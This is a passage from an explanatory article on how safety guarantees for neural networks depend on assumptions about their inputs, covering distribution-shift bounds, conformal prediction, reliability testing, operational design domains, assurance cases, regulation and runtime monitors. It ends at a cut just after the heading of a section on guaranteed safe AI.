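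Much of this independence disappears if engineers train the generator and the classifier on the same photographs, because an omission in the photographs then affects both, as in Wing's circle. They can avoid this by recording new pairs for the generator, preferably in the conditions they expect to be hardest. Wu and colleagues warn that photographing the same street in different conditions may be expensive, but they consider the cost justifiable where safety is at stake.

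## Can a guarantee survive an error in the assumed distribution?

Every description of the inputs will be wrong to some extent, whether engineers write a formula or train a generator. When the description is a probability distribution P, the guarantee can still be useful despite a small error. An engineer can compute an upper limit on the failure rate that holds for every distribution in a family around P, rather than the failure rate under P alone. The limit applies in use if the true distribution Q belongs to that family.

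### Three bounds

P(fail) and Q(fail) are the probabilities of failure under the assumed distribution P and the actual distribution Q. Several methods bound Q(fail) using P(fail), and each relies on a different assumption about how Q differs from P.

The simplest assumption is that P and Q are within a total variation distance of δ. As in identity testing, their failure rates then differ by at most δ:

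Q(fail) ≤ P(fail) + δ.

An engineer may instead limit the density ratio q(x)/p(x), which is how many times as likely an input x is under Q as under P. If the ratio is at most r for every input, adding up the probabilities of the failing inputs gives

Q(fail) = Σ (q(x)/p(x)) · p(x) ≤ r · P(fail).

(For continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum.)

The third assumption is that something moves each input by at most ρ, as a sensor bias does. If a moved input x′ fails, the original input x was within ρ of a failing one. Therefore

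Q(fail) ≤ P(some failing input lies within ρ of x).

*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) defines the corresponding distance between two distributions P and Q as the smallest ρ such that the inputs of P can be paired with those of Q with no pair more than ρ apart.

If a network provably classifies everything within ρ of an image correctly, that image adds nothing to the right-hand side of the displacement bound. Certified accuracy at radius ρ is therefore a lower limit on ordinary accuracy after any shift that moves each image by at most ρ without changing its class. For the CIFAR-10 network with a certified accuracy of 66.0% at 2/255, accuracy after such a shift would be at least about 64.6%, after subtracting the 1.4-point sampling margin.

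### The shifted sensor again

In the two-input example, x₁ is 1, so the network fails when x₂ is zero or less. A sensor bias lowered the mean of x₂ from 0.5 to 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and raised the failure rate from 0.62% to 6.7%. The three bounds give very different limits for this shift.

The two bell curves cross at 0.4. Readings below that value have a probability of 69.1% under Q and 30.9% under P, so the total variation distance is 0.383. The first bound is 0.62% + 38.3%, or about 39%, which is valid but almost six times the true rate.

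The density ratio is e^(2 − 5x₂). It is 7.4 at x₂ = 0, more than 1,000 at x₂ = −1, and grows without limit as x₂ decreases, so no finite r bounds it. If a physical limit makes the sensor report every reading below −0.1 as −0.1, the largest ratio is 16.9 and the second bound is 10.5%.

For the displacement bound with ρ = 0.2, the engineer needs the probability under P that x₂ is at most 0.2, which is 6.7%. The bound equals the true rate because the bias moves every reading towards failure by exactly the permitted amount.

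These calculations use the true size of the shift, which the engineer would not know in advance. The table also shows what happens if the engineer guesses too low.

| Assumption about the shift | Claimed limit on failures | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation at most 0.383 | 39% | Yes |
| Total variation at most 0.05 | 5.6% | No |
| Density ratio at most 16.9, with readings cut off at −0.1 | 10.5% | Yes |
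| Displacement at most 0.2 | 6.7% | Yes |
| Displacement at most 0.1 | 2.3% | No |

The false claims follow correctly from a false assumption about the sensor, so the choice of distance and radius is a claim about the world and needs evidence. A manufacturer who has measured the largest possible bias can support a limit on displacement, but it's much harder to imagine a measurement that would support a limit of 0.05 on total variation.

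A limit on displacement is not always the best choice. The Covid detector's error rate among positive results is about 1% in the general population but 50% at the hospital with many SARS patients. A limit on displacement does not describe this change, because the hospital has different patients, not altered X-rays. SARS patients are about 50 times as common among the hospital's positive results, which multiplies the error rate by 50.

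Both kinds of change can happen together, so Aolaritei and colleagues study families of distributions in which every input may move by up to a fixed amount and a fraction of the inputs may then change arbitrarily. Suppose every reading of x₂ may drift by up to 0.2, and a loose wire also replaces 2% of the readings with arbitrary values. Adding the two allowances gives a bound of 8.7%.

### Limiting the average movement

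Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) brought this approach to neural network training in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*. They limit how far inputs move on average, rather than how far each input moves. Their Wasserstein distance is the smallest average movement needed to turn P into Q, where each input's movement is usually measured as squared distance.

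To find the worst average loss within a distance ρ, they charge a price γ for movement. For each input z₀, they look for the changed input z that gives the highest loss after subtracting the charge:

φ(z₀) = max over z of [loss(z) − γ · cost(z, z₀)].

For every distribution in the family, the average loss is then at most

γρ + the average of φ under P.

This holds for any γ, and the best choice of γ makes the bound exact.

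In the sensor example, a bias of 0.2 gives a mean squared shift of 0.04. If each failure counts as a loss of 1 and γ is 5, moving a positive reading x₂ down to zero incurs a penalty of 5x₂², which is less than the loss of 1 only if x₂ is below 0.447. The average of φ is 0.187 and γρ is 0.2, so the bound is 38.7%, compared with 6.7% when each movement was limited to 0.2. Limiting only the average gives a much weaker result because it also permits shifts that leave most readings unchanged and move those closest to zero by up to 0.44.

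Computing φ for a real network means searching for the worst change to each example. Sinha and colleagues show that this is intractable in general for ReLU networks. If the loss is smooth and γ is high enough, the search objective has a single peak, which a simple uphill method will find. They therefore replace ReLU with a smooth function and accept protection against only small to moderate shifts. On MNIST, their network classified at least 99% of the test digits correctly, and the single-peak condition held for 98% of the training data.

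Their certificate also needs a term for the error in estimating averages from a finite sample. They concede that this term may make the bounds too large for security-critical use, and their plots of the certificate omit it. They also choose γ first and then calculate the radius of robustness that training achieved. The certificate is valid for other radii but tightest at this one, which comes from the training procedure, not from any measurement of how inputs change.

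Formal verifiers can handle families of distributions too. Berrada and colleagues verified that a network has low confidence on images unlike its training data, for a whole class of noise distributions. They measured how well confidence separates these images from ordinary ones, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. Their method raised the proved minimum score from 5% to 23%, which is still below the score for guessing.

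### Conformal prediction under shift

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, lets a system return a set of answers and limits how often the set misses the right one. For a 90% guarantee, an engineer might proceed as follows:

1. Set aside 99 labelled examples that played no part in training.
2. Score each example by how badly the network's prediction fits the true answer.
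3. Take the 90th smallest score as the threshold.
4. For a new input, return every answer whose score is at most the threshold.

If the new example comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks, so the set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the distribution is unknown and the network is poor, though a poor network makes the sets larger. The 90% is an average over inputs, so coverage may be much lower for a particular kind of input.

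The ranking argument fails if the new example comes from a different distribution. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, tested this on 1,503 measurements of noise from wing sections. Prediction intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so 90.2% of the time without a shift, but only 82.2% of the time when the researchers resampled the test data to favour some conditions over others.

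They restored it to 90.8% by weighting each calibration score by the density ratio, so that conditions that had become more common counted for more. This correction requires the density ratio, which they knew exactly because they had created the shift themselves. It also requires that the relation between inputs and answers has not changed, an assumption that statisticians call covariate shift. That assumption might hold for a new camera angle, but it would fail if a new disease produced the same symptoms.

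In practice, engineers have to estimate the ratio from many unlabelled inputs collected after the shift, so they can't make the correction in advance. The guarantee is exact only when the ratio is known (*KMM-CP*, 2026). Weighting also requires P to include every kind of input that occurs under Q. If an engineer calibrated a detector only in dry weather, there are no wet examples to weight more heavily.

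Weighting also makes a sample less informative, because a few examples may carry most of the weight. By a standard approximation that Tibshirani and colleagues use, 1,000 calibration readings taken before the sensor bias would be about as informative as 370 taken after it. This loss is tolerable even though the density ratio has no upper limit, because very large ratios occur only for extremely rare readings. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows more generally that the accuracy of the weighted method depends on averages of the ratio, not on its maximum.

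Averages also help when nobody knows the ratio itself. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average under P of (q(x)/p(x) − 1)², and it gives another limit:

Q(fail) ≤ P(fail) + √(χ² · P(fail) · (1 − P(fail))).

For the shifted sensor, χ² is 1.72 and the limit is 10.9%, much better than the 39% from total variation. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, use distances of this type to raise the conformal threshold. The resulting sets keep their coverage for every distribution within a chosen radius.

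If the true shift is larger than the chosen radius, the promised coverage may fail. Cauchois and colleagues call the choice of distance and radius a longstanding problem. They suggest searching the existing data for large subgroups with poor coverage and choosing a radius that would protect them. This heuristic is sensible if future inputs will be a new mixture of familiar ones, but it still relies on existing data, so it does not avoid the circularity Wing describes.

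*When Environments Shift* (2026) explains how to adjust the threshold for the combined family of Aolaritei and colleagues. The allowance for replaced inputs raises the percentile used for the threshold, and the allowance for movement adds a fixed amount to the threshold. For a target of 90% with 2% of inputs replaced, the engineer would use the 92nd percentile of the scores, then add the largest change in score that the permitted movement could cause.

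### Verifying a controller for many starting conditions

Dutta, Caprio and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks*, want a guarantee before they have any data from the shifted distribution. They study simulated robots whose performance depends on the state in which they start. The aim is to find a level of performance that a robot reaches at least 95% of the time, for every distribution of starting states in a family. Their algorithm has five steps:

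1. Simulate the robot from randomly chosen starting states and record its performance.
2. Train three small neural networks to predict performance from the starting state. The highest and lowest of their predictions serve as upper and lower estimates.
3. Use a verifier called Sherlock to find the starting state where the two estimates are furthest apart.
4. Simulate 200 more runs from a small region around that state and retrain the three networks. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there have been 20 rounds.
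5. Use Sherlock to find the smallest lower estimate anywhere in the explored regions, and subtract a safety margin.

Each distribution in the family is a mixture, with weight 1 − α on a reference distribution spread over the explored regions and weight α on an arbitrary distribution. Every member is therefore within total variation distance α of the reference.

Tests of the method covered ten control tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, from balancing a pendulum to getting a humanoid figure to stand up, with starting states made up of 4 to 47 numbers. On every task, more than 99% of 20,000 further runs performed better than the predicted minimum.

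Dutta and colleagues also compared their prediction intervals with conformal prediction and with a robust version that allows for a distribution shift of a chosen size. The target was 95% coverage.

| Method | Tasks that reached 95% without a shift | Tasks that reached 95% with a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Robust conformal prediction, radius 0.02 | not compared | 10 of 10 |
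| Method of Dutta and colleagues | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The comparison is less favourable to the new method than it looks. The shift hardly changed the average coverage of ordinary conformal prediction over the ten tasks, which was 94.7% without the shift and 94.8% with it. The new method also achieved its coverage partly by giving wider intervals. They were wider than those of robust conformal prediction on seven tasks, and 35 times as wide for the single pendulum.

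The proof of the theoretical guarantee assumes that the true distribution belongs to the family and that training has found the exact minimum of the loss function, which training cannot ensure. Sherlock's proof covers the three prediction networks but not the simulator, and the link between them rests on 4,200 simulated runs. Users need not know the size of the shift in advance, which Dutta and colleagues regard as a key advantage, but someone still has to choose α, which has the same role as δ in the first of the three bounds.

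### Operational profiles

To estimate how software will fail under conditions that vary between users, reliability engineers write an operational profile, which is an estimate of how often each kind of input occurs in use. John Musa of Bell Labs popularised the idea in the early 1990s. If engineers choose test cases in the same proportions as the profile, the share of failed tests is an estimate of the failure rate in use.

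The table gives invented figures for a pedestrian detector in two cities.

| Conditions | Pedestrians missed | Share of encounters, first city | Share of encounters, rainier city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 0.1% | 70% | 50% |
| Rainy day | 0.3% | 20% | 30% |
| Dry night | 0.5% | 7% | 8% |
| Rainy night | 5% | 3% | 12% |
| All | | 0.32% missed | 0.78% missed |

The overall miss rate more than doubles, although the detector is the same. With a profile, the company can calculate the new rate without repeating its tests. Even if it knew only that no condition is more than four times as common in the second city as in the first, the density-ratio bound would limit the miss rate to 1.3%. Both calculations assume that the detector performs equally well in the same conditions in either city, and neither covers snow if the table has no row for it.

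Xingyu Zhao, Yi Dong and colleagues have adapted operational profiles to neural network classifiers. They divide the input space into small cells and estimate, for each cell, how likely an input is to fall into it and how often the network misclassifies inputs there. They multiply the two numbers for each cell and add up the products to get a failure rate. Evidence of local robustness can supply the second number, so this is one way to combine such evidence with information about how the network is used. The calculation is simple when the input is a few sensor readings. The space of possible images has far more cells than anyone could collect examples for, so engineers have to rely on a model of which images are likely.

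### The rule of three

Testing a system on representative inputs takes few assumptions, but it takes many tests to support a low failure rate. If the true rate is p, the probability that n independent trials all succeed is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, the chance of seeing no failure is 4.97%. An engineer who sees no failure in 3,000 trials can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. For other large values of n, the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The same rule gives the earlier figures of 300 trials for 1% and three billion flying hours for one failure per billion hours. If one trial fails, the engineer needs about 4,740 trials in total to support the same limit.

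The trials have to be representative of real use. If an engineer takes 3,000 readings of x₂ spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, the two-input network makes no mistakes and the rule gives a limit of 0.1%. After a bias of 0.2, the network fails on 12.5% of readings. The engineer could allow for a total variation distance of 1% between the trials and real use, but this would raise the limit to 1.1%. Another 27,000 successful trials would lower it only to 1.01%, because more trials from the same source reduce the sampling error but not the 1% allowance.

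The trials also have to be independent, and consecutive video frames are not. A recording of 3,000 frames from 100 encounters with pedestrians may provide little more evidence than 100 independent trials, for which the limit is 3%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, account for this dependence with a second unknown, the probability that one failure follows another.

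For very rare events, the rule requires more testing than is usually possible. American drivers have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles, so showing that a self-driving car does no worse would take about 300 million miles without a fatal accident. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, note that Waymo, one of the leading developers, had driven just over 20 million miles by then.

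### Starting from a cautious belief

Other evidence, such as a careful design process or an earlier version's record, can reduce the testing required. Bayesian statistics represents such evidence as a prior, a probability distribution for what the assessor believes about the failure rate before seeing the test results. However, few assessors can justify a complete distribution, and a convenient choice may be too optimistic. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao and colleagues use, requires only a few beliefs that the assessor can defend. It then calculates the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give. The result is again a guarantee over a family of distributions, but these distributions describe possible failure rates instead of inputs.

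Suppose an assessor is 50% confident that a system meets its design target of one failure in 10,000 uses, and wants to claim that it fails at most once in 1,000. The most pessimistic prior puts the other 50% just above one in 1,000. A run of 3,000 successes has a probability of 74% if the rate is exactly at the design target and 5% if it is just above one in 1,000. Confidence in the claim therefore rises to

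(0.5 × 0.74) / (0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 94%.

An assessor who began with only 10% confidence in the design target would end with 62%. The result depends heavily on the starting belief, but everyone can see that belief and argue about it.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that the records must be detailed as well as representative. They consider a monitor that can stop a car from carrying out a planned manoeuvre. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre, but some logs record only that it failed, not how. They find that an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously may still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

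Sorting the failures is difficult too. If the monitor makes the car brake and nothing happens, that does not show that braking was necessary. Someone has to simulate what would have happened without braking, and how the failure is classified depends on that simulation. Their example log contains 50,000 decisions, with two failures of each kind. It covers only dry city streets by day, speeds of 10 to 15 metres per second and one version of the software. They treat even a slightly different range of speeds as a separate set of conditions, so an assessor would need further evidence to apply the result there.

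## How are input assumptions documented and monitored in practice?

A company that relies on evidence collected under particular conditions has to write those conditions down and check during operation that they still hold. Suppose a carmaker decides to use its pedestrian detector only on camera images taken in daylight without snow. Its engineers have to express that condition in data, in a proof and in a check that runs in the car, and the meaning of the condition can change at each step.

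### From a phrase to a data requirement

The phrase would first appear in the detector's operational design domain (ODD), the documented conditions the engineers designed it for. Both parts of the phrase are vague. "Daylight" could mean the hours between sunrise and sunset, which include noon on a dark forest road, or a minimum amount of light. "Without snow" could refer to snow in the air, on the road or on the lens, each of which affects the picture differently.

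The table shows the phrase at each stage of one possible process. The numbers are invented, but 1,000 lux is roughly the light level on a dull, overcast day.

| Step | Daylight | Without snow |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | At least 1,000 lux at the camera | None in the air, on the road or on the lens |
| Data requirement | Images from 1,000 lux upwards, including low sun | No snow in the training images, some in the images that test the monitor |
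| Input set of the proof | Recorded streets, with brightness multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3 | No term for snow |
| Check in the car | Light sensor | Snow detector that uses the camera image |
| Response to a warning | Driver takes over | Driver takes over |

The operational design domain (ODD) allows low sun, which causes glare, but brightening or darkening a recorded image of a street does not produce glare. The proof therefore covers fewer conditions than the ODD, even though the engineers would call both "daylight".

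*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a six-stage process for arguing that a learned component is safe enough for the system around it. Developers following it specify how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced their data must be. Relevant images, for example, come from a camera mounted where the car will carry it. In the guidance's example, complete data for a car that drives at all hours includes sunlight, cloud, country roads lit by headlights and urban street lighting. Data for a daylight detector is cheaper to collect because it needs only the first two, but the detector's behaviour at dusk is then unknown.

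Accuracy also covers the labels, such as the point marked as the position of a half-hidden pedestrian. Balance matters because a data set can include every condition but have very few examples of some. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for predicting kidney failure in which 93.6% of the training data came from men. Similarly, the carmaker could meet a requirement for "sunlight and cloud" with pictures taken almost entirely around noon.

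Aviation engineers separate the operational domain of a whole system from the operational design domain (ODD) of its machine-learning part. For example, an aircraft may fly at night even though the neural network that processes its camera images works only by day. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) includes both the range and the distribution of conditions in its definition of an ODD, which therefore overlaps with an operational profile. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on translating assumptions about the system into requirements for the machine-learning part.

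EASA's guidelines also ask developers to show that they have covered the ODD completely, with no critical gaps. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out that this is difficult with existing methods when there are many parameters. An ODD described by ten conditions, each divided into five ranges, has almost ten million combinations. Covering them all would still not show that the engineers had listed every relevant condition.

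### Recording the claim and the doubts

An assurance case, also called a safety case, connects these documents in a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Hawkins and colleagues draw theirs as a diagram in which a broad claim branches into narrower ones until each has evidence to support it. Side notes record the context, assumptions and justifications. The carmaker's top claim might be that the detector finds every pedestrian within 40 metres in daylight without snow. One branch would lead to the proof, another to the road tests and another to the monitor.

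Such an argument can look complete because its authors recorded only what supports it. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University therefore proposed that authors also record defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt the argument. Authors must then either find evidence that removes each defeater or leave it in the case for reviewers to see.

| What the doubt concerns | Example for the detector | Evidence that could remove it |
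|---|---|---|
| The claim | It may miss people in dark clothes under trees | Trials on a shaded road |
| The evidence | The light sensor may have read too high while engineers collected the data | Calibration records |
| The step from evidence to claim | The proof covers changes in brightness, but low sun also causes glare | Tests on photographs taken towards the sun |

This works only if people seriously look for doubts. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but in his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found it full of errors. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

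When developers use formal verification as evidence, Hawkins and colleagues require them to justify in writing that the property they prove represents the safety requirement. Local robustness often fails this test. They write that a user learns little about how a network will perform in rain from the fact that it tolerates pixel changes of less than 0.06 around one image. They consider such a bound meaningful only after someone translates it into terms that matter in the application, such as a steering angle.

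They also require developers to show that the proof's assumptions about the operating environment are valid. However, Hawkins and colleagues leave this claim undeveloped, so developers have to look elsewhere for a way to support it.

### What standards bodies and regulators ask for

ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023), an international standard specifically on formal methods for neural networks, calls the set of possible inputs a domain and requires developers to define it by clear attributes of the environment. For a system that captures faces, one attribute might be a minimum face size of 40 pixels in width and height. The standard only recommends ("should" rather than "shall") that training data be representative of later inputs. It also warns that a local robustness proof does not extend to other samples in the data set.

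Most of the rules for aircraft are still proposals. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that an AI system works safely within its declared operational domain and that developers control how representative their data are. It suggests that authorities ask where the domain's boundaries lie, what the system should not be used for, and how the operator will detect data drift after deployment. These are the right questions to ask about an input assumption, but the paper gives no criteria for a good answer.

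EASA gives more detailed guidance in its Concept Paper on AI. The second issue dates from March 2024, and EASA proposed a third in June 2026, taking comments until 12 August. Separately, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the consultation on those specifications closed in March, that EASA has yet to publish its responses, and that a second proposal will follow.

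Manufacturers will also need an agreed way to meet such rules. The aviation standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are preparing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983. EUROCAE opened a draft for comments in August 2025, and slides by Jahn (2025) from that month gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's latest annual report (2026) still lists the standard as under development. The page for the responsible EUROCAE group, *WG-114*, gives target dates of 31 December 2026 for the standard and mid-2027 for reports on use cases and reinforcement learning.

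Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its environment, and the Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this. The article does not require a formal proof or set a numerical level.

These duties were originally due to start applying in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate.

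Article 15 does not apply directly to cars or aircraft, because the Act leaves it to the EU to add its requirements to the separate laws for vehicles and aviation. EASA describes its November 2025 proposal as a response to the part of the Act that includes Article 15. The carmaker would likewise have to consult the vehicle approval rules.

### A proof with a monitor attached

A light sensor can check for daylight, but a car also needs a runtime monitor, a component that checks whether the proof's assumption holds for the current image. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) made such a check possible in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* by stating the assumption in terms of values inside the network instead of pixels.

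One study examined a network developed by Audi that turns a camera image into the next point a car should drive to and the direction it should face there. The network serves as a standby for another system. One requirement was that the network never suggest steering far left when the road bends right.

Nobody can define "the road bends to the right" in pixel values. If the verifier starts from every possible image, it always finds counterexamples, such as pictures without any texture, that experts reject as unlike anything the camera would see. Cheng and colleagues used assume-guarantee verification, in which engineers prove a property under an assumption and check the assumption separately. Their method has four steps:

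1. Run the training images through the network, and record the lowest and highest value of each neuron in a layer near the output.
2. Train a small second network, the characteriser, to recognise from that layer whether the road bends to the right, using images that people have labelled.
3. Ask a verifier whether any values within the recorded bounds make the characteriser report a right bend while the main network steers far to the left.
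4. If there are none, install a monitor that checks the layer for every new image and warns when a value is outside its bounds.

The verifier analyses only the characteriser and the layers after the recorded one, so it does not have to analyse all the neurons in a network that can have millions. The bounds were often too loose because, as with interval arithmetic, they allow combinations of values that never occur together. In some cases, Cheng and colleagues therefore also recorded the smallest and largest differences between neighbouring neurons, which the monitor can check too.

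They proved that the network never steers far to the left on a right bend, as long as the assumption holds. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight ahead, and they suspect the network itself is at fault. For some other conditions, such as traffic in the next lane, the characteriser did little better than chance. They attribute this to the late layers discarding information irrelevant to the steering output. The carmaker could have the same problem with snow, because a layer that keeps only what is useful for finding pedestrians may contain no information about the weather.

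### What the monitor guarantees

Let v(x) be the values in the recorded layer for an image x, and B the set of values within the recorded bounds. The proof establishes that

for every image x, if v(x) is in B and the characteriser reports a right bend, the network does not steer far to the left.

The property holds for every image on which the monitor gives no warning, including one taken in snow or on a road that nobody recorded. The training images came from one stretch of the German A9 motorway, but the theorem does not require them to be representative. If they aren't, the monitor may warn more often on other roads. The monitor replaces an assumption about all future images with a condition that the car can check for each image as it arrives.

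The theorem does not establish that the characteriser identifies right bends correctly. Cheng and colleagues allow for this with a probability γ, the share of all images in which the road bends to the right but the characteriser does not report it. They then claim the guarantee with probability 1 − γ, provided that the network behaves safely on any right bends in the training data that the characteriser missed. For rare conditions, 1 − γ can be misleading. If 1% of images show a right bend and the characteriser misses half of them, γ is 0.5%. The guarantee then holds with probability 99.5%, even though it leaves out half of the right bends.

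Suppose engineers monitor the two-input network with score ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and record the ranges from the first proof by hand, 1.1 to 1.9 for the first neuron and 0.1 to 0.9 for the second. The network then provably returns "positive" whenever the monitor raises no alarm.

| Situation | Reading | Neuron values | Monitor | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly damp sensor | (1, 0.3) | 1.3 and 0.7 | Silent | Positive, correct |
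| Wet sensor | (1, −0.1) | 0.9 and 1.1 | Warns | Negative, wrong |
| Unusually high readings | (1.4, 0.9) | 2.3 and 0.5 | Warns | Positive, correct |
| Frozen sensor, when the true values are (1, −0.5) | (1, 0.5) | 1.5 and 0.5 | Silent | Positive, wrong |

The monitor detects the wet sensor, which the proof alone could not do. In the last row, the theorem is still true and the monitor works correctly, but the answer is wrong because the sensor has stopped responding. A check that the readings keep changing would reveal this, but an engineer would have to think of adding it.

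### False alarms and missed inputs

Cheng and colleagues give no figures for how often their monitor warns on ordinary images. The ranking argument behind conformal prediction provides a limit. If a new image and n recorded ones are independent and come from the same source, the chance that a given neuron sets a new minimum or maximum is at most 2/(n + 1). With k neurons, therefore,

P(false alarm) ≤ 2k/(n + 1).

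For 100 neurons and 10,000 recorded images, the limit on the false alarm rate is 2%. With a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, this would allow up to 36 false alarms a minute on average. Reducing the limit to one an hour would take about 22 million independent images. The actual rate may be much lower, since several neurons may exceed their bounds on the same image. Engineers can also reduce false alarms by ignoring warnings that last for a single frame or by widening the bounds, but wider bounds make the property harder to prove.

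Hawkins and colleagues mention other monitors, which compare inputs statistically with the training data or use the network's confidence in its answer. Confidence is an imperfect guide to whether an input is familiar. In 2023 Jingyang Zhang and colleagues published results from OpenOOD, a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar images. One test paired a photograph from a class the network knew with one from an unknown class, so guessing would pick out the familiar photograph 50% of the time. A standard ImageNet classifier gave the familiar photograph higher confidence in about 85% of pairs when the unknown classes were very different from the known ones, and in about 76% when they were similar.

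Better monitors can improve on these figures, but Zhen Fang and colleagues proved in 2022 that detecting unfamiliar inputs is not learnable in general without further assumptions. The detector is trained only on familiar examples, yet it has to work for any unfamiliar distribution it meets. One obstacle is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. If rain lowers a reading from 0.5 to 0.3, and dry weather sometimes produces 0.3 as well, no rule based on that reading alone can tell the two apart. Fang and colleagues also proved impossibility results for cases without overlap, and identified conditions under which learning is possible.

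Their theorem rules out a universal alarm that would detect even conditions nobody has thought of, without assumptions about what those conditions are like. The engineers would have to justify these assumptions too. The carmaker can still build a good snow detector by training it on pictures of snow.

Even a good snow detector gives many false alarms where snow is rare. Suppose it snows during 1% of driving time, and the detector recognises 95% of the snowy minutes but also reports snow in 1% of the others. In 100,000 minutes of driving, it gives 950 correct warnings and 990 false ones, and it misses 50 minutes of snow. Drivers may stop reacting to the warnings once they learn that about half are false.

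### After the warning

A warning helps only if the system can do something safer than continuing. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a car measures the light and hands control back to the driver when it falls below the documented level. At 70 km/h, a driver who needs five seconds to take over will travel 97 metres, more than twice the carmaker's claimed pedestrian detection range of 40 metres. EASA makes the same point about aircraft, noting that placing a human in the loop is not enough and that the role also requires training, alerts and a way to recover.

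The driver's warning time depends on how the assumption fails. Light fades slowly at dusk, so the car can warn the driver several minutes ahead. At the entrance to a tunnel, daylight ends within a second or so, and the car would need a map to anticipate it. The car can't give any advance warning when a lump of wet snow lands on the lens.

Some systems can fall back on a second source of information. The Audi network is a standby, so if its monitor issues a warning while the main system is working, the car can ignore the network. But a standby matters most when the main system has failed, and a warning then leaves the car with neither. Snow on a shared camera could disable both systems at once. The car would then have to slow down and stop, which is dangerous on some roads, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop.

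In October 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The agency wanted to know whether the system could detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately. The investigation shows that a regulator may treat the monitor that detects such conditions and the fallback that responds to them as safety questions in their own right, though opening an investigation does not establish a defect.

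The engineers also have to maintain the monitor, because retraining the network makes both the recorded bounds and the proof out of date. They must renew both before releasing an update. They can also learn from the warnings. If the monitor interrupts one winter journey in ten, the carmaker knows that "daylight without snow" does not describe how its customers drive, and it can collect winter data or stop selling the feature in places with long, snowy winters.

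## Do proposals for provably safe AI face the same limit?

The carmaker's monitor checks the detector's inputs. When an AI system runs a power grid or gives medical advice, people also want to know what its outputs will cause. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending formal guarantees to these consequences. Its 17 authors include Jeannette Wing, who asked how anyone can trust the specification of D, and Christian Szegedy, whose 2013 work drew attention to adversarial examples.

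### A world model, a safety specification and a verifier

A guaranteed safe AI system, as they define it, comes with three components:

- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system affects the world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects in terms of that model
- a verifier, which checks the system or its outputs against the specification and produces a certificate that others can audit.

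The guarantee may be a proof for every input or an upper limit on the probability of harm. Either way, it is relative to the world model, which has the same role as E in E, M ⊨ P.

In one proposed example, a language model translates a program from C to Rust. The verifier has to prove that both versions do the same thing and that the new one lacks certain security flaws. The world model consists of limits on the program's inputs, which are an ordinary precondition, and assumptions about what an attacker can do.

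Most of their other examples need a model that also predicts. The proof for the taxiing aircraft already used a small predictive model, consisting of the image generator and the equations of motion. For a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues add to the model the behaviour of other road users and the preferences of the people involved. The model should include every future effect that matters to the specification.

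Some of those effects are changes in how people behave. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a million safe miles on the road may stop being good evidence if drivers get used to autonomous cars and become more aggressive around them. They raise this as a weakness of road tests, but a world model would have to predict the same change.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each kind would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Causal models that experts have fully audited rank higher, followed by models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. The top level uses no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. Such a specification makes no assumption about the world that could be false, but it can be as uninformative as the Lipschitz property of the two-input network, which still held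 when a wet sensor led to a wrong answer.

### The objections of Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds

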